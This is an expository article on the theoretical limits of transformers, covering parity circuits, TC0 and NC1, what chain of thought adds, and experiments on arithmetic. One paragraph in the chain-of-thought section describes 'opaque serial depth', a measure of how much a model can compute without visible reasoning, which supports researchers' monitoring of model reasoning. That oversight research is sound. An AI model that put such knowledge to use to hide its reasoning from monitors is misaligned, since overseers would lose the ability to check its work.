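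The parity of a string of n bits can be computed by reading it from left to right and flipping one bit of memory at every 1, but this takes n steps, each of which depends on the one before. A circuit can instead compute the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, then pair up the results, and so on, which takes 4 rounds for 16 bits and 16 rounds for 65,536 bits. The parity of two bits a and b is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), so each pair needs a fixed number of gates. The total number of gates therefore grows in proportion to n, while the depth grows only with the logarithm of n.

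Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so deciding a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists study how size and depth grow with n, and they usually require polynomial size, meaning that size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

If the circuits for different input lengths can be chosen independently, a circuit family can decide problems that no algorithm can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the input is a string of N ones and the correct answer is yes if the Nth program in some fixed list eventually stops. No algorithm decides this for every N, but for any one N the answer is a single bit, which can be built into the circuit for that length. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be uniform, meaning that one efficient procedure constructs the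 circuit for every length. In a common version, the procedure has only about log N bits of working memory.

### Parity in AC0, TC0 and NC1

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With some inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the remaining inputs are 1, for any k. NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length.

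Parity is hard for AC0. In a depth-2 circuit that computes the parity of an n-bit string as an OR of ANDs, each AND must take every bit as input. If an AND left out one bit, flipping that bit would change the parity without changing the AND's output. The circuit therefore needs one AND for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings with an odd number of 1s.

Extra depth reduces the circuit's size. A depth-3 circuit can compute the parity of 256 bits by splitting them into 16 blocks of 16, computing the parity of each block in two layers, and computing the parity of the 16 results in two more. The two middle layers can use the same kind of gate, so they can merge into one. The table gives the number of gates, excluding NOT gates, for this construction at several depths and for the other two kinds of circuit.

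| Bits | AND/OR, depth 2 | AND/OR, depth 3 | AND/OR, depth 5 | Two-input gates (depth) | Majority gates, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,769 | 73 | 59 | 45 (8) | 17 |
| 256 | 6 × 10⁷⁶ | 1.1 million | 1,353 | 765 (16) | 257 |
| 65,536 | 10¹⁹'⁷²⁸ | 3 × 10⁷⁹ | 290 million | 196,605 (32) | 65,537 |

The majority circuit works by counting. For each k from 1 to n, one gate tests whether the string has at least k ones. If the string has five ones, gates 1 to 5 output 1 and the rest output 0. The last gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts the outputs of the even-numbered gates, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the number of ones is even, the result is 0.

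In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved that every AND/OR circuit of depth d that computes parity needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), so no such circuit can improve on the construction in the table except in the constants in the exponent. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, directed AI coding agents to write a version of the proof that Lean, a proof checker, accepts.

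The proof sets most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs a 1, so both become constant. The bottom two layers are then simple enough that an AND of ORs can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs, or the other way round, and merged with the layer above. The circuit loses one layer of depth but must still compute the parity of the bits that are still free, or its opposite. Repeating this leaves a circuit of depth 2 whose ANDs check too few bits to compute parity.

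Parity is therefore outside AC0 but inside both TC0 and NC1. Progress on lower bounds has been slow even for AC0. Håstad's theorem shows that depth-3 circuits for parity must have size at least 2^(c√n) for some constant c > 0. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), an OpenAI paper from the same year was the first in four decades to exhibit an explicit function whose depth-3 circuits of a standard type must grow faster than 2^(c√n) for every constant c.

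### From attention to threshold gates

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and then changes these lists layer by layer. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward step. In attention, the model multiplies the list at each position by three fixed tables of numbers to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i in an input of n tokens, it then computes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

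weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (e^score(i, 1) + … + e^score(i, n))

yᵢ = weight(i, 1) v₁ + … + weight(i, n) vₙ

where d is the length of the keys. The result y is a weighted average of the values, in which positions with a high score count for more. In a language model the sums include only the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward step multiplies the list at each position by another fixed table, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies again.

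A single pass consists of long sums and functions of one or two numbers. Researchers usually assume that the model stores each number in a few times log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For an input of 65,536 tokens, log₂ n is 16.

Products, exponentials and divisions then have constant-depth circuits because a lookup table can store their results. Two 16-bit numbers have 2³² possible combinations, which is n² when n is 65,536. The circuit has one AND gate for each combination and one OR gate for each bit of the rounded result. This would be an impractical way to build a multiplier, but the number of gates is polynomial in n and the depth is 2.

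Adding n numbers one after another takes a circuit whose depth grows with n. Threshold gates avoid this with the same method as in the parity circuit. To add 3, 1, 2 and 2, which have two bits each, the circuit has one gate for every possible total from 1 to 12, and each gate tests whether the sum is at least that large. A bit worth 2 feeds into each gate twice. The gates for 1 to 8 output 1 and the gates for 9 to 12 output 0, so the total is 8. A layer of ANDs finds where the outputs switch from 1 to 0, and a layer of ORs writes the total in binary. If each of the n numbers has a few times log n bits, the largest possible total is still at most a fixed power of n, so the circuit has polynomial size.

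Each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of gate layers, and stacking transformer layers stacks the circuits. If each took 30 gate layers (an invented figure), a 100-layer model would become a circuit of depth 3,000, whether the input had 100 tokens or 100,000. Only the number of gates grows with the input, and the same simple rule produces the circuit for each length. The model's single-pass decisions therefore lie in uniform TC0.

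### Precision matters more than width

Michael Hahn proved some of the first limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). He studied hard attention, in which each position takes its value from the single highest-scoring position. He showed that such a model cannot decide parity unless the number of its layers or attention heads (parallel copies of attention within a layer) grows with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a later proof that these models lie in AC0.

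Hahn also found a weakness in ordinary soft attention. Because attention averages over n positions, changing one input bit typically moves the average by only about 1/n. Under his assumptions, the output probabilities for odd and even strings grow closer together as the strings get longer. A model that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits eventually rounds such a small difference away, while log₂ n bits are enough to keep it. The results therefore depend on whether precision grows with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that soft-attention models with a fixed number of bits lie in AC0, and those with a logarithmic number lie in TC0.

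William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the TC0 result for soft attention in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), using circuits that a procedure with logarithmic memory can construct. They also conjectured that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2025) extended the result to far higher precision, using circuits that an even simpler procedure can construct.

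These results left open whether a much wider model could escape TC0. Svete and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if both its width and its precision grow as powers of n. A wider model can hold more intermediate values, but each layer still computes only weighted averages, which constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute.

For transformers that receive extra filler tokens, they could also say exactly which problems each kind of model decides:

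| Number of layers | Bits per number | Problems the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | AC0 |
| Fixed | Growing with log n or faster | TC0 |
| Growing with log n | Fixed | AC1 |
| Growing with log n | Growing with log n | TC1 |

AC1 and TC1 are the versions of AC0 and TC0 in which depth may grow with log n. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n⁵ gates. Filler tokens carry no information, but they let the model devote a position to each gate. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) had already established such equivalences with AC0 and TC0 for fixed depth. For a model without filler tokens, the table gives only an upper bound on what it can compute, and Svete and colleagues conjecture that realistic models can compute strictly less.

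A model needs about log n bits at each position to tell n positions apart, so the equivalences hold only if width times precision reaches that amount. Increasing width beyond that does not enlarge the class of problems the model can decide. Svete and colleagues encoded where each position should attend using only two numbers per position, each with logarithmic precision.

TC0 contains the sum of n numbers and, as Krishnan and Mossel (2026) note in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, the product of n numbers. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest a smaller class in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, where they write that fixed-depth, fixed-precision transformers without intermediate steps cannot add numbers of many digits. If a model gets long additions wrong in a single pass, membership in TC0 cannot be the reason. The model may have too little precision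 or size, or its training may not have found a suitable method. Yuan and colleagues' report that rotary position encoding, a popular way of giving a model the order of its tokens, does not take the model out of TC0 is better supported.

### Problems provably outside uniform TC0

Some decidable problems are certainly beyond a single pass. The proof compares how much memory different problems need.

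A machine with very little memory can evaluate a uniform threshold circuit of constant depth. It starts at the output gate and goes through that gate's inputs one at a time, counting the 1s. Each input comes from another gate, which it evaluates in the same way one level down. At each level it stores the current gate, the current input and the count so far. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 60 bits per level, or 600 bits at depth 10. It doesn't need to store the circuit, because uniformity lets it work out any part of the wiring when needed. Since the depth is constant, the memory grows only with log n.

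By the space hierarchy theorem, machines with substantially more memory can decide strictly more problems. Some problems decidable with polynomial memory therefore cannot be decided with logarithmic memory. These problems lie outside uniform TC0, because every problem in uniform TC0 can be decided with logarithmic memory.

Evaluating quantified Boolean formulas takes more than logarithmic memory. One such formula is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", where x and y are each true or false. It is true because y can always be the opposite of x, but it becomes false if the order is changed to "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true". A program can evaluate any such formula by trying all the combinations, and it needs only polynomial memory because it can reuse the same space for each one. Every problem solvable with polynomial memory can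 be translated into a formula of this kind using only logarithmic memory. If logarithmic memory were also enough to evaluate the formulas, it would be enough to solve all those problems, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem.

So no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can evaluate all such formulas in a single pass, and neither can any uniform family of transformers with polynomial width. The result does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

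The limits that can be proved for a single pass depend on uniformity. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the theorist Lance Fortnow compares a neural network's weights to the wiring of a non-uniform circuit, because long training produces them in advance and they change whenever a company trains a larger network. A single model with fixed weights is uniform, since it uses the same weights for every input length. A series of models, each trained for longer inputs than the last, can be non-uniform, because there may be no simple procedure that describes all their weights. Fortnow notes that nobody has proved that non-uniform TC0 circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes much harder problems than quantified formulas. No theorem therefore rules out such a series solving NEXP problems in a single pass, though few experts expect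 it and Fortnow says it would be incredibly surprising.

### The unproved gap between TC0 and NC1

Many claims that transformers cannot carry out long chains of operations in a single pass rest on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can count n bits in logarithmic depth, but nobody has proved that NC1 contains a problem outside TC0.

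In the recursive majority problem, the input bits are the leaves of a tree, and each node above them takes the majority of its three children. For the nine bits 110 110 000, the three groups give 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1, although only four of the nine bits are 1. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) uses the problem to model how a student's mastery of advanced concepts depends on mastery of basic ones. The tree has log₃ n levels, so the problem is in NC1, but whether it lies outside uniform TC0 is an open problem. If it does, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve it for all lengths in a single pass.

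Theorists have proved that a monotone threshold circuit can need exponential size to compute a tree of alternating ANDs and ORs if its depth is reduced by one layer. Monotone threshold circuits are weaker than general threshold circuits because changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Transformers have negative weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Liu and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on recursive majority, separately for each tree size. The models were right on 79.7% of new examples with 27 input bits and on 68.4% with 729. At every size, their accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a small network given only the share of 1s in the input, so the transformers had apparently learned to count the 1s and ignore the tree. When the training also rewarded correct answers for the smaller subtrees, models reached nearly perfect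 accuracy on trees of three and four levels. The failures on small trees therefore show a limit of the training and can be explained without any conjecture about TC0.

The separation of TC0 from NC1 was still open in August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. It was very probably still open in early December. Fortnow's coverage of November's results, which continues up to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published on 3 December, includes no such separation, although one would have been major news. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP differs from VNP, settling a version of P versus NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers, but Fortnow explains that this result does not carry over to circuits that compute with bits.

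The known lower bounds are close to what a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would need. A threshold circuit of depth d needs roughly n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires to compute the parity of n bits. At depth 5 the exponent is 1.012, so for a million input bits the bound is only about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constants. According to *TC0 wires*, a bound of this form for a complete problem of NC1 (one to which every other problem in NC1 reduces) would separate the classes if it held with every number above 1 in place of 2.41. A bound of n^(1 + ε) wires for evaluating Boolean formulas, with the same positive ε at every depth, would also separate them.

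For general circuits of two-input gates, an AI model may have found the first bound of this kind that grows faster than n. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it in a long OpenAI paper of November 2026 on matrix multiplication. The argument implies that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive a. Earlier bounds for such problems were linear. As of early December, independent specialists had not yet verified the result. Even if it holds, it does not separate TC0 from NC1, because a shallow circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

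One obstacle is that a common style of proof probably cannot work. A typical lower-bound proof identifies a property that most functions have, that no function in the weak class has, and that is easy to test from a function's full table of values. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, TC0 contains functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, so no such property can exist for TC0. Krishnan and Mossel prove that the same difficulty affects neural networks with weights of limited precision. If an explicit yes-or-no problem needed ever more layers in such networks, even when their width can grow as any power of n, it would lie outside TC0.

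Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, and decades of failure to compress problems like recursive majority into constant depth support this belief. But such beliefs can be wrong. Many theorists expected 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, to need essentially n² steps, but a slightly faster algorithm appeared in 2026. The claim that a single pass cannot evaluate nested formulas of every length should therefore include the condition "if TC0 differs from NC1".

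### What the limits mean for a model of a given size

None of these theorems identifies a particular input that a particular model must get wrong. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough lookup table solves every problem, including quantified formulas. If a model with a trillion parameters could use one parameter for each possible input, it could cover all strings of about 40 bits. A thousand times as many parameters would add about 10 bits to that length.

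The theorems describe how fast size or depth has to grow with the length of the input. In the parity table, the depth-3 circuit for 256 bits has about a million gates, which is easy to build. At 65,536 bits it needs 3 × 10⁷⁹ gates, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The length at which a fixed-depth circuit becomes impractical depends on the constants in the theorem, and for transformers nobody has worked these out precisely enough to name a length at which a given model must fail.

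The assumption of constant depth also fits real models only loosely. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that larger models tend to have more layers, so it might be better to treat depth as growing. Fortnow replied that it is hard to match asymptotic theory with real systems. His impression was that networks had recently been getting shallower and wider, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

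The gap between TC0 and NC1 may matter little in practice for models with hundreds of layers. A tree of three-way majorities over 256,000 bits, one for each token in a large context window, has 12 levels. If a model handled one level with every four layers (an invented figure), it would need 48 layers for the entire window. A model with 100 layers could then solve recursive majority on any input that fits in its window, even if TC0 differs from NC1. Training might not find that solution, though, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests.

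Extra layers help greatly with problems that have this tree structure. If four layers handle one level of the tree, doubling the number of layers from 24 to 48 squares the number of input bits the model can handle, from 729 to 531,441. If each step instead depends on the previous one and there is no known shortcut, doubling the layers only doubles the number of steps the model can compute. It is also unproved that any problem solvable in polynomial time has no such shortcut, since, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, even whether TC0 equals polynomial time remains open.

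Extra width cannot generally replace layers. In the parity table, a circuit for 65,536 bits needs 3 × 10⁷⁹ gates at depth 3, which is infeasible, but only 290 million at depth 5. Krishnan and Mossel prove a similar tradeoff for plain networks without attention. Their network receives n bits and must compute exactly the product of the square roots of selected prime numbers. A network with n + 1 layers of constant width can do this, but one with d layers of width w can do it only if w^d is at least about 2ⁿ. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, the minimum widths are as follows.

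| Layers | Width needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 32 |

This theorem holds only because the output must be an exact real number. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute any polynomial number of the output's first binary digits, so the tradeoff may disappear for a model that rounds its numbers. Proving a similar theorem at every depth for problems with yes-or-no answers would again require a lower bound against TC0.

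Svete and colleagues conclude that, once precision is logarithmic, developers do better to use sequential computation for more depth than for more precision. The researchers obtain the same classes whether a model has additional layers with their own parameters or repeats one block of layers, so a developer can add depth without adding parameters.

Loss reveals little about the difference between width and depth. In the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, shallow, wide networks reached nearly the same loss as deep, narrow ones, perhaps because few tokens of web text depend on a long chain of operations. A model with few layers can perform more sequential steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input.

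## What writing out intermediate steps adds

A language model appends each token it writes to its input, then runs all its layers again to produce the next one. In a single pass, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of work in sequence. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, it can do up to 100,000 layers of work, because each pass can start from what the previous one wrote. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly how much this adds to what a model can compute, and it is a great deal. In practice, some trained models fail at problems that one pass could in theory solve, and others fail even when they write out every step.

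### Each token is another pass

Writing out an intermediate result gets around the depth limit of a single pass because the written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. Later passes can also read the numbers that earlier passes computed inside the layers, but only in layers above the one that produced them.

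The written text therefore works as the model's memory, and each token from a vocabulary of 50,257 holds at most 15.6 bits. The content of the text also matters. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the intermediate steps would have been, and did no better than when it answered directly. Dots, like other filler tokens, give the model more positions to compute in parallel, but they don't carry intermediate results forward.

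Researchers who want to monitor a model's reasoning want to know how much it can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and computes upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a similar measure mostly tracks the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly over recent years. Scaling up has so far added little sequential depth to a single pass, much less than models have gained from longer chains of thought.

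### Parity as a running tally

A model can follow the usual parity algorithm by writing the algorithm's one bit of memory as a token for each input bit. For the string 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0, the passes go as follows.

| Pass | Last tally | Input bit the model looks up | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
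| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A ninth pass turns the last tally into the answer. Each pass only looks up one of four combinations, so the number of layers need not grow with the length of the string. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this method works for every regular language, meaning every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide by reading the input once. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 written tokens.

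The difficult part is finding the right input bit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model compares position q with position k through the score

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. For positions 4 and 5 the score is 0.9989. For 99 and 100 it falls short of 1 by only about five billionths, and in general the shortfall for neighbours is about 1/(2k⁴). Telling them apart takes roughly 4 log₂ k bits, so 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant bits, begin to confuse neighbouring positions after the first 60 or 70. This is why the theorem lets precision grow with the logarithm of the length.

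Parity illustrates how written steps help but not the full gain, because a single pass with logarithmic precision could in principle decide it too. A better example is a shuffling problem with five cups. Each input symbol is one of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups, and the question is whether they end up where they began. A model that writes out steps can keep a running record of the cups' arrangement, which has 120 possible values instead of parity's two. In 1986 David Barrington proved that any problem in NC1 can be translated into such a sequence of shuffles. A single pass with logarithmic precision can therefore solve the shuffling problem at every length only if TC0 equals NC1.

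### From logarithmic to polynomial numbers of steps

The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. The table combines the results of Merrill and Sabharwal with those of Li and colleagues, for models with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

| Written steps | Steps if n = 65,536 | What the model can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
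| About log n | 16 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | 65,536 | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time or more than about n memory |
| About n² | 4.3 billion | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps doesn't extend what a model can decide, because a circuit can try every possible chain of thought at once. If the model writes 16 tokens, each a yes or a no, there are only 65,536 possible chains. The circuit checks them in parallel, finds the one the model would have written, and outputs its answer. With a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible chains. The theorem still holds because that number grows only as a power of the input length n, but nobody could build the circuit, so 16 well-chosen tokens may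 still help a real model a lot.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that polynomially many steps are enough for every polynomial-time problem by letting each token record one step of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The token holds the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The model can find the symbol under the machine's head without copying out the tape. It adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

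A model that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If it writes t tokens after an input of length n, it makes about n + t passes, each attending to at most n + t positions. An ordinary program can reproduce this computation in about (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is polynomial in n whenever t is.

Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each token is the output of one gate in a circuit. The model's position encoding, which normally marks the order of the tokens, lists the type and inputs of every gate. A circuit of T gates takes about T written tokens, however deep it is. But each input length needs its own circuit, and so its own model, which means the result describes a series of models. The series can be non-uniform, meaning that no single algorithm has to generate all the models, so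 in theory it can solve some problems that no algorithm can. Li and colleagues also prove that extra width doesn't let models solve more problems if the number of steps may grow as any power of the input length n. With a fixed limit such as n² steps, wider models can solve strictly more problems.

### What the theorems assume

All these constructions need a context window that holds the input and every written step. With a window of 256,000 tokens, a method that writes one token per input bit works for inputs of up to about 128,000 bits, and a method that writes n² tokens for an n-bit input works only up to about 500 bits.

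The other assumptions differ. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, compare what each construction needs to simulate a Turing machine for up to t steps:

| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed | Fixed | log t | Fixed | Hard |
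| Li and colleagues | Fixed | log t | Fixed | t (log t)² | Soft |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | (log t)³ | Soft |

For a million steps, ignoring constants, Li and colleagues' model needs 400 million parameters and Brösamle and Eckstein's needs about 8,000. Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for every length, but they change how it normalises its numbers and use an idealised attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction with ordinary soft attention that handles every length with one model, and it takes exponentially many steps.

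Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which assumption better predicts what real models need by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles. The models wrote out a search, trying a digit and backtracking when it failed, and they broke down once the search grew beyond a certain length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests that more precise numbers should help, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Larger models handled longer searches, as Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction suggests. This is only one task, but it is evidence that the older theorems put the bottleneck in the wrong place.

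### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Researchers usually report a model's compute as one number, which doesn't show how much of it must be sequential. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and simulating physical systems, needs more sequential steps and not just more parallel compute. A hundred easy Sudokus and one hard one may take the same total work, but only the easy ones go faster with more processors.

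A problem is called parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the input length, and inherently serial otherwise. The main example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on a given input. It is P-complete, so every polynomial-time problem translates into it efficiently, and a shallow method for solving it would give a shallow method for all of them.

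P-completeness is proved, but calling P-complete problems "inherently serial" requires the unproved assumption that some polynomial-time problem has no shallow circuits. Liu and colleagues adopt this assumption as a widely held belief. Proving it would also show that TC0 differs from polynomial time, which is still an open question. The paper nonetheless calls transformers without written steps "provably incapable" of solving general mathematical questions, a claim that depends on this assumption and on a further hypothesis that such questions are inherently serial.

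Some problems also look serial when they aren't. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's new value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 unless the three cells are 000, 111 or 100, and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting a row many steps later. Rule 90, under which a cell becomes 1 only if its two neighbours differ, looks just as serial. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right differ, so one comparison gives its value without running the steps.

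Experiments suggest that sequential steps can be more useful than parallel compute. In one that Liu and colleagues cite, longer chains of thought beat majority voting among several shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks, for the same total number of tokens. In another, a network that learned to control a simulated humanoid did better with 8 layers of width 256 than with 4 layers of width 4,096. But voting is a weak use of parallel compute, since the attempts can't build on one another, and these results don't rule out a better parallel method.

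Repeating a computation does not always make it serial. Diffusion models start from random noise and clean it up over many passes, but Liu and colleagues prove that even infinitely many passes leave the model in TC0 if each pass is in TC0 and the output has a fixed size. They also accept that their hypothesis concerns the hardest cases, so a parallel method may solve most instances that arise in practice, or come close enough to the right answer.

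### Small models with and without written steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four problems. One was adding numbers modulo 7, which shallow circuits can do. The other three were composing permutations of five objects, evaluating circuits, and repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime. No known circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve these three.

One experiment compared three set-ups to separate the effect of sequential steps from the effect of more informative training. In the first, models saw only the final answers. In the second, they also learned to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back. In the third, they wrote the intermediate results and read them back. On the shuffles, models without written steps were mostly right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five. Models that read their steps back did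 well even with few layers. The second and third set-ups gave models the same extra information in training, so much of the difference between them must come from reading the steps back.

This is the clearest experimental support for the theory, though the models were small and the training data spelled out the right steps.

### Multiplication in 2023 and since

Multiplication became the best-known test of whether large models can carry out a procedure. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%. Both fell to nearly zero on longer numbers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Training far past the point where accuracy levelled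 off did not help. This extra training cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for written steps.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure. They also suspected that writing one token at a time creates a fundamental obstacle that no step-by-step instruction could remove. Their evidence supports the first claim for GPT-3, but later models are evidence against the second.

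*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models with and without long reasoning were excellent at addition, but all the models without long reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better, and used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. That is far more than long multiplication on paper requires, so the tokens must provide something besides sequential steps.

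Models that answer directly still struggle with multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small base models on nearly 17,000 products without letting them write out steps. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. Qwen's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, and 93% of its wrong tens digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even, against 44% expected by chance. The model seems to compute the size of the answer and some properties of its digits separately, and to fail at combining them.

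Written steps make a larger difference on problems designed to require them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy without reasoning fell quickly to the level of random guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its token use grew in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with reasoning, but it was right only about 75% of the time on larger instances of the majority problem, which asks whether most of the input bits are 1. Both models found the largest number in a list almost perfectly without reasoning.

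Reasoning models are not reliable on every procedure. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested arithmetic in base 7, where the written method is the same as in base 10 but the tables are unfamiliar. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-14B, multiplied six-digit numbers correctly on 14% of first attempts and solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. If it had the same 14% chance on every problem each time, it would have solved about 99% of them in 32 attempts, so some problems were much harder for it than others.

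### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The theorems about written steps show that some setting of the weights solves a problem. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their results do not show that a model can learn to use the steps. An upper bound such as TC0 applies to every setting of the weights, so it also limits what training can produce. But the usual training methods may still fail to find weights that solve a problem within that bound.

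Multiplication is an example, since it lies in TC0. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model that had learned to multiply without writing out the steps. Its training, called implicit chain of thought, starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The model had learned which distant digits each digit of the answer depends on. According to the paper, the architecture can represent these dependencies, but ordinary training on next-token prediction does not encourage a model to find them.

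Papers disagree about why the links are hard to find. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out. On paper, each step of long multiplication involves two digits and a carry that sit close together, but writing the problem as a single line of text moves them apart. Both papers agree that simply adding parameters to an ordinary transformer does not solve the problem.

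A model can also fail to use a procedure it has learned because of how it was trained. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models on multiplication problems, only 10% or 25% of which included the working. The rest gave just the answer. When such a model always picked its most likely next token, it skipped the working and got almost nothing right. When it sampled tokens according to their predicted probabilities, its accuracy in some runs was close to the share of examples with working. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the correct answers, which the model reached by writing out the steps, and accuracy rose from about 0 to 100%.

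For some tasks there is now a proof that training finds the right weights. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) study a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The model must follow a chain of changes, such as a = −1, b = +a, c = −b, and write down each value in turn. They prove that it learns to do this on short chains, even when the changes are shuffles of several objects, a problem outside TC0 if TC0 differs from NC1.

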